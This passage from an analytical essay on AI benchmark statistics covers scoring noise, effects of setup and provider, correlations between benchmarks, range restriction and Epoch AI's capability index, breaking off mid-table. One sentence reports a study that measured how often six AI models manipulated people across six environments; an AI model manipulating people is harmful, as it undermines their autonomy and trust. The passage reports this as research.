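- **Averaging checkpoints.** When the team scored models by their average over all 30 benchmarks, averaging over the final checkpoints as well raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3%. Many individual benchmarks barely changed.
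- **Scoring probabilities instead of answers.** The team calculated how much probability a model gave to the text of the correct answer, adjusted for length. This raised decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks. On Minerva MATH the ratio rose from 1.9 to 88.6, and decision accuracy from 51%, about as good as a coin toss, to 90%.

The researchers suggest that a low ratio may be a sign of poor questions, because 10 of the 20 MMLU subjects with many labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, since MMLU has 57 subjects and about seven would be on both lists by chance.

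We can't use the results for small models to pick the best benchmarks for frontier models, because the signal depends on the models in the sample. Very small models solve almost none of the problems in GSM8K, a school maths test, so its ratio was only 1.2, while much stronger models may all score near the top. The method is also hard for outsiders to apply to frontier models, since companies rarely release checkpoints or full answer probabilities. Heineman and colleagues limit their conclusions to the two kinds of prediction they tested and to noise from training, not from the test setup. Still, a frontier benchmark also needs scores that differ between models by much more than they fluctuate, and the MMLU subset shows that having more questions doesn't guarantee this.

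### Prompts, tools and providers

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four widely used programs for running GPQA Diamond and finds that each uses a different prompt, with default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried various prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when the setup stayed the same. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reported the range as an effect of configuration, without this caveat.

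Developers' own scores on GPQA Diamond also mostly agree with independent ones. Epoch AI compared them for eight models, one per developer, and found no significant differences, with gaps of at most 2.8 points. The comparison was somewhat lenient because Epoch AI's standard errors include luck in the choice of questions, which affected both scores alike since the developers used the same questions. Still, gaps of this size are unsurprising if a developer ran the benchmark only once. The ten-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not among the eight, is more than three standard errors.

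The setup matters much more when a model works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools. The software around the model, called a scaffold or harness, supplies the instructions and tools and often manages the model's memory. Epoch AI found that changing this software alone moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so a score of 70% has a standard error of only about 2 points. Repeating the runs with the same setups would make each score more precise but would not remove the difference between setups.

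The choice of provider, the company whose servers run the model, can matter even more. The open model GLM-4.6 scored anywhere from about 80% to below 40% on GPQA Diamond depending on the provider, according to The Decoder's reading of a chart by Epoch AI. Much of this spread reflects technical failures, such as rejected requests and responses cut short. Epoch AI normally fixes such errors before publishing a score, but in this experiment it counted a question as wrong if errors persisted after up to three retries. Some providers also set length limits too low for a proper test. The larger gpt-oss model, for example, needs more than 32,000 tokens (word fragments) on GPQA Diamond. Faulty service affects new models most, at the time when people most want to know how good they are.

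Evaluators can also turn noise into bias by choosing which result to report. If single runs of the same model vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of six runs will be about 2.5 points too high on average. Trying six setups and publishing the best score has the same effect, even if no setup is better than the others.

Setup differences also affect capability indices. Ho and colleagues note that the scores they took from outside sources generally weren't produced with the same agent software for every model. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a setup difference that changes a score by 11 points near the midpoint would shift the capability estimate by about 2 index points.

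### The two setups for ARC-AGI-3

In November 2026, which model led on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the setup. This benchmark consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, but it did so only with a special setup, as Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported a score of 70.3% for Astra on the standard setup, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Claude therefore leads by almost 9 points on the standard setup, while a table of each model's best published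 score would put Astra 21 points ahead.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups in its report on the previous version of Astra. On the standard one, every model has the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. The earlier Astra's scores depended far more on the setup than on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed:

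| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, the model scored higher with no reasoning effort than it did on the standard setup with maximum effort. The adapter's best run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. On the standard setup, the reasoning budget alone changed the score by 45 points, so even a shared setup gives a fair comparison only if evaluators also report the budget.

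OpenAI had already objected to the standard setup in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how retaining reasoning and compressing long histories tripled the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the new score as 38.3%, above the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series, accepted such settings if they are available to all customers and not made for the benchmark. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies may make comparisons unfair, but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

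ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. The standard setup compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it, which is more relevant to a customer who will use those features. But Astra's 100% doesn't show that it beats Claude under equally favourable conditions. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the developers' own agent software raised Claude Opus 5, an older and weaker model than Fable 5.2, from about 30% to 99.95%.

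## Correlations between benchmarks: the effect of score range and release dates

The correlation between two benchmarks depends on what they measure and on which models were tested on both. For the same two benchmarks, the correlation tends to be high across models released over many years and low across models of similar capability.

### Seventeen benchmarks compared

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across all 136 pairs of 17 benchmarks in its public database. Few models have scores on every benchmark, so Epoch AI included only benchmarks that share at least five models with each of the others. It used rank correlations because saturation makes the relationship between two benchmarks' scores nonlinear, which would lower an ordinary correlation even if both benchmarks ranked the models in the same order.

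Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. (One passage in its description of the method swaps these two figures, but Epoch AI's newsletter confirms that the higher one is for pairs in the same category.)

The gap between 0.79 and 0.68 is small. If skill at mathematics had little to do with skill at coding, mathematics benchmarks should correlate much more strongly with each other than with coding benchmarks. Epoch AI takes the broad agreement between benchmarks as support for describing capability with a single number, as its index does. But it advises caution because of the small number of models behind each correlation and the range of models tested.

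### What five models can establish

Five models can be ranked in 120 different orders. If two benchmarks were unrelated, all 120 would be equally likely, and 14 of them would give a rank correlation of 0.7 or more. So about 12% of unrelated pairs would look at least as closely related as Epoch AI's typical pair. Swapping two neighbours in one of two identical rankings lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, which is already too low to be significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test. With five models, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal is significant.

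More models help, but slowly. These are approximate 95% intervals around an observed correlation of 0.73:

| Models in common | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.43 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.19 to 0.93 |
| 15 | 0.35 to 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.57 to 0.84 |

The approximation is crude for five models, and intervals for rank correlations are slightly wider. Still, five models are too few to distinguish a close relationship from no relationship.

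Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, found the same instability in real scores. They analysed more than 50 benchmarks and over 200 models, mostly with Kendall's tau. This rank correlation is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. When they drew small random sets of models, the standard deviation of tau approached 0.25. Tau between Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the number of models. They recommend using at least 10 models.

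Measured agreement also depends on which benchmark is used for comparison. AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions, had a tau of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, although all three are meant to measure similar abilities. These values mean that AlpacaEval 2 ordered about 91% of model pairs the same way as Chatbot Arena and about 79% the same way as MT-Bench. Perlitz and colleagues therefore suggest comparing a new benchmark with an average of several established ones. They also found that ordinary correlations were about 0.2 higher than tau for the same benchmarks, so a rule such as "above 0.8 means agreement" is stricter when applied to tau.

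Correlations that are individually too noisy to be informative can provide good evidence when averaged. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Zaman and colleagues that measured how often six models manipulated people in six environments. With six models, the rank correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so a single pair of environments provides little evidence. The average correlation over all 15 pairs was 0.055. If the rankings were unrelated, that average would have a standard deviation of only about 0.12, so the result is good evidence against a strong common ranking across environments.

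By the same reasoning, chance alone wouldn't produce Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 over 136 benchmark pairs, even though many pairs share models and so are not independent. The correlation for any one pair is much less reliable, and so is the gap of 0.11 between the two kinds of pairs.

### Release dates as a common cause

Correlations between benchmarks also depend on when the tested models were released, and testing more models would not fix this. Newer models are better at almost everything, so two benchmarks can rank models similarly just because both rank new models above old ones. Epoch AI gives the example of Time Horizons, a benchmark from the AI evaluation organisation METR. It estimates how long a task can take a human expert before a model's success rate falls to 50%. The tested models range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those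 two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so it has far fewer such easy comparisons. That alone may lower its correlations with other benchmarks.

We can estimate how large this effect might be. Suppose two benchmarks measure unrelated skills, and scores on both rise over time. If the release date is the only thing that links them, the correlation between them is

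r(A, B) = r(A, date) × r(B, date)

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between its measure of capability and release date across 757 models. Two benchmarks that each followed release date that closely, and had nothing else in common, would correlate with each other at about 0.77 (0.88 × 0.88), which is higher than Epoch AI's median correlation. Single benchmarks probably follow release date less closely than a measure built from many, which would lower the figure. For example, two benchmarks that each correlated with release date at 0.7 would correlate with each other at 0.49.

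So the median correlation of 0.73 is weak evidence that the 17 benchmarks measure one ability, unless we know how widely the models' release dates were spread. The narrow gap between categories is weak evidence for the same reason, because a shared time trend raises correlations both between mathematics and coding benchmarks and within each field.

*The Price of Intelligence* acknowledges that almost any competent measure of capability would pass a comparison with release dates. As a harder check, it estimates models' ability separately from each of five benchmarks with question-by-question results, and compares these estimates with the overall measure. The median rank correlation was 0.73, but the correlation for chess puzzles was only 0.10.

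A correlation between two benchmarks should include their shared trend if the question is whether both show progress since 2023, but the trend is misleading if the question is whether they measure the same skill or would give similar results for this month's new models. Epoch AI notes that METR Time Horizons and FrontierMath have some high correlations with other benchmarks even though current models differ on them.

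### Range restriction

A narrow sample causes the opposite error, a problem that psychologists who study hiring and admissions call range restriction. If an employer hires the applicants with the highest scores on an aptitude test, it sees job performance only for people whose scores differ little. Luck and other qualities then account for more of the differences in performance, so the test seems to predict performance badly, even if it was very good at separating strong applicants from weak ones. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called judging a selection exam by its results within the selected group a "time-honoured fallacy".

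Suppose benchmarks A and B correlate at r across a wide sample of models. Take the variance of B's scores in that sample as 1. Then A's scores account for r² of the variance, and scatter accounts for the other 1 − r². Now keep only models with similar scores on A, so that the standard deviation of A's scores falls to a fraction u of its former value. The part that A accounts for falls to r²u², while the scatter stays at 1 − r². The new correlation is the square root of A's share of the new total:

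r' = ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.9 and u = 0.3, the numerator is 0.27 and the denominator is √0.2629, or about 0.513, so r' is about 0.53. Two benchmarks that agree closely over the full range seem to agree only moderately in the narrow one. The table gives more examples:

| Spread of the narrow sample (u) | Full correlation 0.9 | Full correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
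| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

A spread of 0.3 is realistic for a sample of only the past year's leading models. In Epoch AI's fitted trends, the best models rose 41 points on the index, from about 123 in March 2023 to about 164 in August 2026. Three-tenths of that is about 12 points, which is less than 11 months of progress at the recent rate.

The formula assumes evaluators select models by their scores on A. If they select models by release date instead, the restriction is indirect, acting through a third variable related to both benchmarks, and the correlation can drop further. Suppose A and B correlate at 0.9 only because both measure the same capability, each with some noise. If the spread in capability falls to 0.3 of its full value, the correlation falls to 0.45 instead of 0.53, because both sets of scores now consist largely of noise.

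Perlitz and colleagues observed this effect when they compared random sets of models with sets of neighbours in the ranking, such as the models in places 3 to 7. For the same number of models, the neighbours gave lower correlations, and the difference was greatest for the smallest sets. When they compared Chatbot Arena with MMLU and two other benchmarks, the agreement depended heavily on whether they used the top 5, 10 or 15 models. The top three models were almost never in the same order on different benchmarks. The study's scores date from January 2024 or earlier, but the statistical effect does not depend on the generation of models.

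If two benchmarks have a low correlation in a narrow sample, people choosing among the leading models can't rely on one to reproduce the other's ranking. But the low correlation doesn't show that either benchmark measures capability poorly. The size of the scatter and the slope of the line relating the two sets of scores are better evidence. If models are selected by their scores on A and the line is straight, neither changes when the sample gets narrower. In the example with r = 0.9, the typical error in predicting B from A is 0.44 of B's full-sample standard deviation in both samples. The correlation drops only because the models differ less relative to that error.

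Models that score within a narrow band near the floor or ceiling may also differ widely in capability. The scores on that benchmark alone don't show whether the band is narrow because the models are similar or because the benchmark can't separate them.

### Testing the remedies

One remedy for the release-date problem is to calculate correlations among models released within a short period. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) recommends this for buyers choosing between models available at the same time. It removes most of the time trend, but it also leaves fewer models and can introduce range restriction. Including small and cheap models as well as the flagships helps with both problems. Epoch AI's data contain 12 models released in July 2026, with index values from 145 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 162 for Claude Opus 5, a range equivalent to more than a year of progress at the frontier.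 Benchmarks could still agree across such a group because larger models tend to do better on most tests, and this wouldn't show that they agree about the flagships.

Another approach is to keep all the models and remove the time trend statistically. The usual tool is the partial correlation, which measures how closely two benchmarks agree after subtracting the score that each model's release date would predict:

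r(A, B | date) = (r(A, B) − r(A, date)·r(B, date))/√((1 − r(A, date)²)(1 − r(B, date)²))

If two benchmarks correlate at 0.8, and each correlates at 0.7 with release date, their partial correlation controlling for date is (0.8 − 0.49)/0.51, or about 0.61. For the two benchmarks linked only by date, it is 0.

Zhu applied a related method to a leaderboard from 6 July 2026 run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. The leaderboard had complete scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations, each one model at one reasoning setting. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. Zhu then used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables, or factors, that could explain why the scores rise and fall together. With three factors, the main one accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the variation between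 models on that factor (R² of 0.505).

After Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the main factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop is −5.3 to 32.7 points, so even 96 configurations were too few to show that the share really fell. When Zhu kept only one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points. According to Zhu, an earlier adjustment for model size and training, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, similarly lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48.

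Both results suggest that a common factor remains after the adjustment, although its size is uncertain. But as Zhu acknowledges, later models really are more capable, so subtracting the date trend removes real differences in capability along with any accidental ones. The noise in the scores stays, which makes this another form of range restriction. If all models released on the same day were equally capable, even two excellent benchmarks would have a partial correlation of zero. A low partial correlation is therefore hard to interpret, but a high one is good evidence that two benchmarks have something in common besides the date.

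Evaluators can also widen a narrow sample by running older models on the new benchmark. Old and new models then take the test under the same conditions, a comparison that Zhu says a leaderboard can't supply. This works only for older models that score above the floor. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 from March 2023 scored 92% on GSM8K but 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice questions for a school mathematics contest. On FrontierMath, nearly every model from 2024 scored 2% or less, so adding more such models would produce near-ties at the bottom. Rerunning older models also makes the release-date problem worse, because it adds the easy comparisons between old and new models that raise every correlation. It is more useful for tracking progress over time than for finding out whether two benchmarks measure the same skill.

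Psychologists often correct for a narrow range by running the formula backwards:

r = r'/√(r'² + u²(1 − r'²))

This formula turns a correlation of 0.53 back into 0.9 when u is 0.3. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* warns that the correction is legitimate only with accurate estimates of the spread in both the sample and the full population. For AI models, the full population isn't obvious. It could be every model ever released, or only those that someone might still use. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* explains that the formula also assumes a straight-line relationship and equal scatter throughout, but adds that corrected values are usually less biased than uncorrected ones even when these assumptions fail. The assumptions are doubtful near a benchmark's floor and ceiling, where scores flatten.

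The correction also magnifies sampling error. If the correlation of 0.53 came from 10 models, its 95% interval would run from about −0.15 to 0.87. Correcting both ends gives −0.45 to 0.99, which is too wide to be useful.

The easiest remedy is to report the number of models, their score range and their release-date range beside every correlation. Suppose one benchmark correlates at 0.9 with an established test across 40 models released from 2023 to 2026, which score from 4% to 78%. Another correlates at 0.53 across 12 models released in 2026, which score from 61% to 78%. Most people would prefer the first benchmark if they saw only the correlations, but with the ranges they can see that the second may be just as good. Reporting the ranges doesn't remove either error, but it helps readers see which one may have affected a correlation.

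Perlitz and colleagues recommend reporting the correlation for groups of different sizes, such as 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models. Readers can then look up the value for the kind of comparison they want to make. This works best when both benchmarks have scores for many models.

### From a capability range to a useful lifetime

The time the best models need to cross a band of scores is the benchmark's useful lifetime at the frontier. For a band that runs from a score of 1 − q to a score of q, it is

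lifetime = 2·ln(q/(1 − q))/(αg)

where α is the slope and g is the yearly rise in the best models' index values. With g at 14 points per year and the slopes in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the lifetimes are as follows:

| Score band | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 80% | 11 months | 2.5 years |
| 10% to 90% | 1.5 years | 3.9 years |
| 5% to 95% | 2.0 years | 5.3 years |

These figures roughly match Epoch AI's observation that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, although the wider bands on WeirdML last longer. A benchmark gets its full lifetime only if it is released before the best models reach the bottom of the band. If they already score 50% at release, half of that time has gone.

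How long a benchmark stays in the 20–80% band depends as much on the pace of frontier progress as on the benchmark's slope. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by 6 index points per year. At that rate, the band would have lasted 2.2 years on ARC-AGI and 5.8 years on WeirdML. The faster trend, which Epoch AI fitted to models released up to June 2026, has held up since. The trend line gives about 166 for mid-September, and Epoch AI reports that GPT-6 Astra topped the index that month with 166.

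We can also use the fitted trends to date the bands. ARC-AGI's band runs from an index value of about 139 to 152, which the frontier crossed between October 2024 and September 2025. WeirdML's runs from 128 to 163, which corresponds to the end of 2023 through the middle of 2026. Individual models may do better or worse on a benchmark than their index value predicts. Models behind the frontier reach these levels later. About half of the 2026 models in Epoch AI's data still fall within ARC-AGI's band, so the benchmark can separate them even though it no longer separates the leaders well.

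The conversion shows why a short release window lowers correlations more for some benchmarks than for others. In the 11 months the best models take to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, they go only from about 37% to 63% on WeirdML. If both benchmarks had noise of 6 percentage points and the tested models were evenly spaced over those months, scores would correlate with capability at about 0.94 on ARC-AGI and 0.78 on WeirdML. With models spread over two and a half years, the correlation for WeirdML would also reach 0.94. A comparison based on a single year of models therefore favours steep benchmarks over shallow ones that are better suited to following progress.

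### Detecting a change of pace

Measuring whether progress has sped up requires an even longer record than measuring progress itself, because it means estimating the pace both before and after the change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such a change in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the second version of WeirdML.

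The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked how well it predicted the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a complicated curve just because it is flexible enough to fit past data.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described them best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the study couldn't determine an exact growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

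WeirdML's result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the index had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Each curve needed at least four or five data points, so the test of its predictions could start only in January 2025, after the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Even the earliest fit therefore included data from after the suspected change, and the test could not show whether the old trend alone would have predicted the new models.

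Data from a longer period gives a much more precise estimate of the yearly rate of progress. Suppose that six record-setting models appear each year, at equal intervals, and that their index values scatter by 2 points around the trend. The estimated rate then has a standard error of about 2.9 points with one year of data and 1.0 with two. Doubling the period makes the estimate almost three times as precise because it adds more models and spreads them further apart in time.

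| True change in pace | One year before and after | Two years before and after |
|---|---|---|
| From 6 to 14 points per year | 2.0 standard errors | 5.6 standard errors |
| From 10 to 14 points per year | 1.0 standard error | 2.8 standard errors |

With one year of data on each side of the change, an acceleration from 6 to 14 points per year would be borderline detectable, and a 40% acceleration would be indistinguishable from noise. The table assumes that the date of the change is known. Estimating it from the same data makes detection harder.

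Epoch AI's own estimates show how uncertain the date of the acceleration can be. An earlier analysis used models released as far back as December 2021 and put the acceleration in April 2024, when the rate rose from about 8 to about 15 points per year. The later figures of 6 and 14 come from data that start in March 2023, with separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. In both analyses, the pace roughly doubled. The earliest data are poor, so extending the record backwards adds less precision than one would expect from the number of years added. For example, GLaM, a Google model from December 2021, had an estimated index value of 109 with an interval from 89 to 116. Epoch AI advises caution with estimates from before 2023.

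A steep benchmark would not have helped here. The frontier entered ARC-AGI's 20–80% band in October 2024, after the first reasoning models, so almost all earlier leading models scored too low for the benchmark to measure their rate of progress well. WeirdML's slope is shallow enough to cover both periods, but it lacked scores from enough older models. Epoch AI says the main limit on its analysis is the shortage of benchmarks that span enough releases.

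It is also possible that progress on WeirdML really didn't speed up. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on working under such limits. The three measures that did accelerate draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can train models more easily because computers can check answers automatically. A longer record for WeirdML would help settle whether its pace changed, but finding out whether the acceleration is general would take long-running benchmarks in other fields.

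## Ranking benchmarks by how well they track a capability index

Researchers can judge a benchmark by comparing it with a capability index, which combines scores from many benchmarks so that the luck and peculiarities of any single test matter less. This helps when two benchmarks disagree about a group of models, because the correlation between them doesn't show which is the poorer measure. The comparison is only as reliable as the index, though, and an index built from benchmark scores has some of the same faults as those benchmarks.

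### How Epoch AI fits the index

The ECI uses the logistic formula, in which a model's expected score depends on its capability and on the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the whole table of scores. It uses only the scores, not release dates, developers or computing power.

This is possible because some models take more than one of the tests. Suppose that two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. On the first, model P scores 27% and model Q scores 50%. On the second, Q scores 27% and model R scores 50%. According to the formula, a model that scores 50% is level with the benchmark's difficulty, and a model that scores 27% is about 10 index points below it. So Q is about 10 points above P, and R is about 10 points above Q. That puts R about 20 points above P, even though they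 never took the same test.

In practice the slopes are unknown too, so the fit requires many models that were each tested on several benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which makes 255 unknowns: one capability per model, plus a difficulty and a slope per benchmark. They estimated these from 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme estimates.

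In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty and to compare models directly (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). A Bayesian method starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown, very wide for capability and difficulty, and narrows it with the data. The result is usually 4,000 complete sets of values, called draws, each fitting the scores reasonably well. A model's published index value is its average over the draws, and its 90% interval leaves out the highest 5% and lowest 5% of its values.

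The probability that one model is more capable than another is the share of draws in which it is ahead. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

The new method also estimates a separate noise level, σ, for each benchmark, whereas the least-squares fit treated errors on all benchmarks alike. The noise shrinks near 0% and 100% as sampling error does, so we can express it as a number of questions. A benchmark with noise σ measures general capability about as well as 1/(4σ²) independent questions would. For noise of 0.05, or 5 percentage points at a score of 50%, that is 100 questions. If the benchmark has 1,000 questions, most of its noise must come from something other than the choice of questions, such as different test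 setups or models' particular strengths.

Every draw fixes the two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at 130 and 150, so they have no uncertainty. Every other interval describes a model's position relative to them. This convention matters most for models far from the anchors. Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174 in November 2026, is 44 points above the lower anchor. A 5% uncertainty in the gap between the anchors would alone make Fable's value uncertain by about 2 points.

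A model gets an index value only if at least four of its normalized scores fall between 0.1 and 0.9. Epoch AI then keeps all of that model's scores, including those near 0 or 1. The rule in Epoch AI's *FAQ*, which predates the switch, required only four scores of any size. Under the stricter rule, Epoch AI needs at least four unsaturated benchmarks to place a new frontier model on the scale.

Epoch AI describes the scatter of scores with a beta distribution, which can't produce exactly 0% or 100%, so it changes these scores to 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice. For example, on a benchmark with noise of 0.05 and a slope of 0.21, expected scores of 95% and 99% correspond to capabilities about 8 index points apart. Moving the upper limit from 99.9% to 99.99%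 would make a perfect score about 9,000 times stronger as evidence for the higher capability. The choice of limit can therefore affect the index values of the best models, which get perfect scores most often.

Because Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, a model's index value can change when others are added to the data. GPT-6 Astra's value was 166 in September 2026 and 169 in November, and both new scores and the new method may have contributed to the change. According to Bogaart and colleagues, switching methods moved values by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. Differences of a point or two between values from different months are therefore too small to interpret.

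### How Ho and colleagues tested the method

The index puts well-known models in a sensible order, with GPT-5 above o3 and o3 above GPT-4.5, for example. This is a weak test, because almost any average of benchmark scores would pass it. The predicted scores are more informative. On average, they explained 81% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for all benchmarks with more than 25.

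Ho and colleagues also compared the index with METR's time horizons, the length of task a model completes half the time. They used about 60% of the models in METR's data to fit a straight line from the index to the logarithm of the time horizon, and the rest to check it. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm (R² = 0.85).

They then tried to predict time horizons from single benchmarks. Of the 38 benchmarks, 18 had at least five models in common with METR's data. Their median R² was 0.62, and GPQA Diamond reached 0.75. Six benchmarks did better than the index, including FrontierMath at 0.97, but none of them shared more than 13 models with METR, about half as many as the index did. For SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench, R² was negative, meaning the predictions were worse than giving every model the average time horizon. The SWE-bench Verified result is odd, since METR's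 tasks also consist largely of software work, but it is probably due more to small samples than to the benchmark.

The comparison supports the index, but less strongly than the figure of 0.85 suggests. Time horizons and index values both rise with release date, which inflates their agreement. Each benchmark also had a different set of models in common with METR, so the prediction task was harder for some than for others. A fairer comparison would use the same models for every predictor and include release date as a predictor.

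Another test used only data up to September 2024 to extrapolate the trend in the best models' capability. The forecast was slightly too low for the following year. The researchers had deliberately chosen a difficult cutoff, just before reasoning models appeared. Such a small error is encouraging given that cutoff, but a forecast that misses a change in trend will become less accurate over time.

They also simulated a sudden acceleration, in which models began to improve two, four or eight times as fast while benchmarks became harder at a steady rate. The researchers generated scores from these trends, fitted the index to the scores, and looked for a break in the trend of the best models. With moderate noise, they could detect a doubling in speed within two to three months of its start.

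Noise affected detection time far more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising noise from half to four times its baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster if all models accelerated than if only a quarter did. A fourfold acceleration was detectable only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one.

False alarms were the method's main weakness. In simulations without any acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If 10% of periods contained a real acceleration and the method detected every one, 1,000 periods would produce 100 genuine alarms and about 342 false ones, so only 23% of alarms would be genuine. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for closer study.

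When the researchers applied the same procedure to the historical data, they found that progress became 1.95 times as fast in 2024, just short of their twofold threshold. METR's time horizons also began to rise faster that year. Ho and colleagues estimated that change at about 75%, while Epoch AI later estimated it at 40%.

### Four ways to rank benchmarks

The simplest method is to calculate each benchmark's rank correlation with the index. It is easy to explain and needs no assumption about the shape of the relationship. But it gives one figure for a whole sample of models, and the sample differs between benchmarks. A benchmark with scores from 2023 to 2026 will tend to have a higher correlation than one that covers only this year's models, because newer models tend to score higher on both the benchmark and the index. A benchmark can also have a high correlation while ranking the leading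 models nearly at random, as long as it ranks enough weaker models correctly.

A second option is to compare the noise left over after the fit, the σ that Epoch AI estimates for each benchmark. Range restriction affects σ much less than it affects a correlation. But noise alone doesn't determine precision, because the same scatter matters more on a benchmark whose expected score rises slowly with capability. σ is also less informative for a very difficult test, because if no model has come near 50% yet, the noise at 50% is extrapolated from scores close to zero.

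Some of the leftover scatter can reflect real differences in skill rather than error. This is partly the case on GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a photograph was taken, and where Gemini models beat their predicted scores. A benchmark like this would rank low as a measure of general capability but might be an excellent measure of the skill it tests.

Precision at a chosen capability takes the slope, difficulty and noise into account together. With Epoch AI's shrinking noise, the typical error in a capability estimated from one benchmark score is

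error = 2σ/(α√(μ(1 − μ)))

where μ is the expected score at that capability and α is the slope. This method makes the user say which models the benchmark is for. The Bayesian draws could also show how certain the resulting ranking is, since each draw contains a difficulty, slope and noise level for every benchmark. The share of draws in which one benchmark is more precise than another is the probability that it really is more precise.

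The most demanding method checks how well a benchmark predicts an index computed without it. A researcher would remove the benchmark from the data, refit the index, and use some of the models to fit a curve that predicts the new index values from the benchmark's scores. The benchmark's error is the typical difference, in index points, between the predicted and actual index values for the remaining models. A fair comparison of benchmarks uses the same models for each, or at least models of similar capability. Unlike the other three methods, this one tests the benchmark on models that weren't used to fit the curve.

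### Three invented benchmarks

Consider three hypothetical benchmarks. A and B have the same difficulty and noise, but A is much steeper. C is harder and noisier.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| B | 150 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
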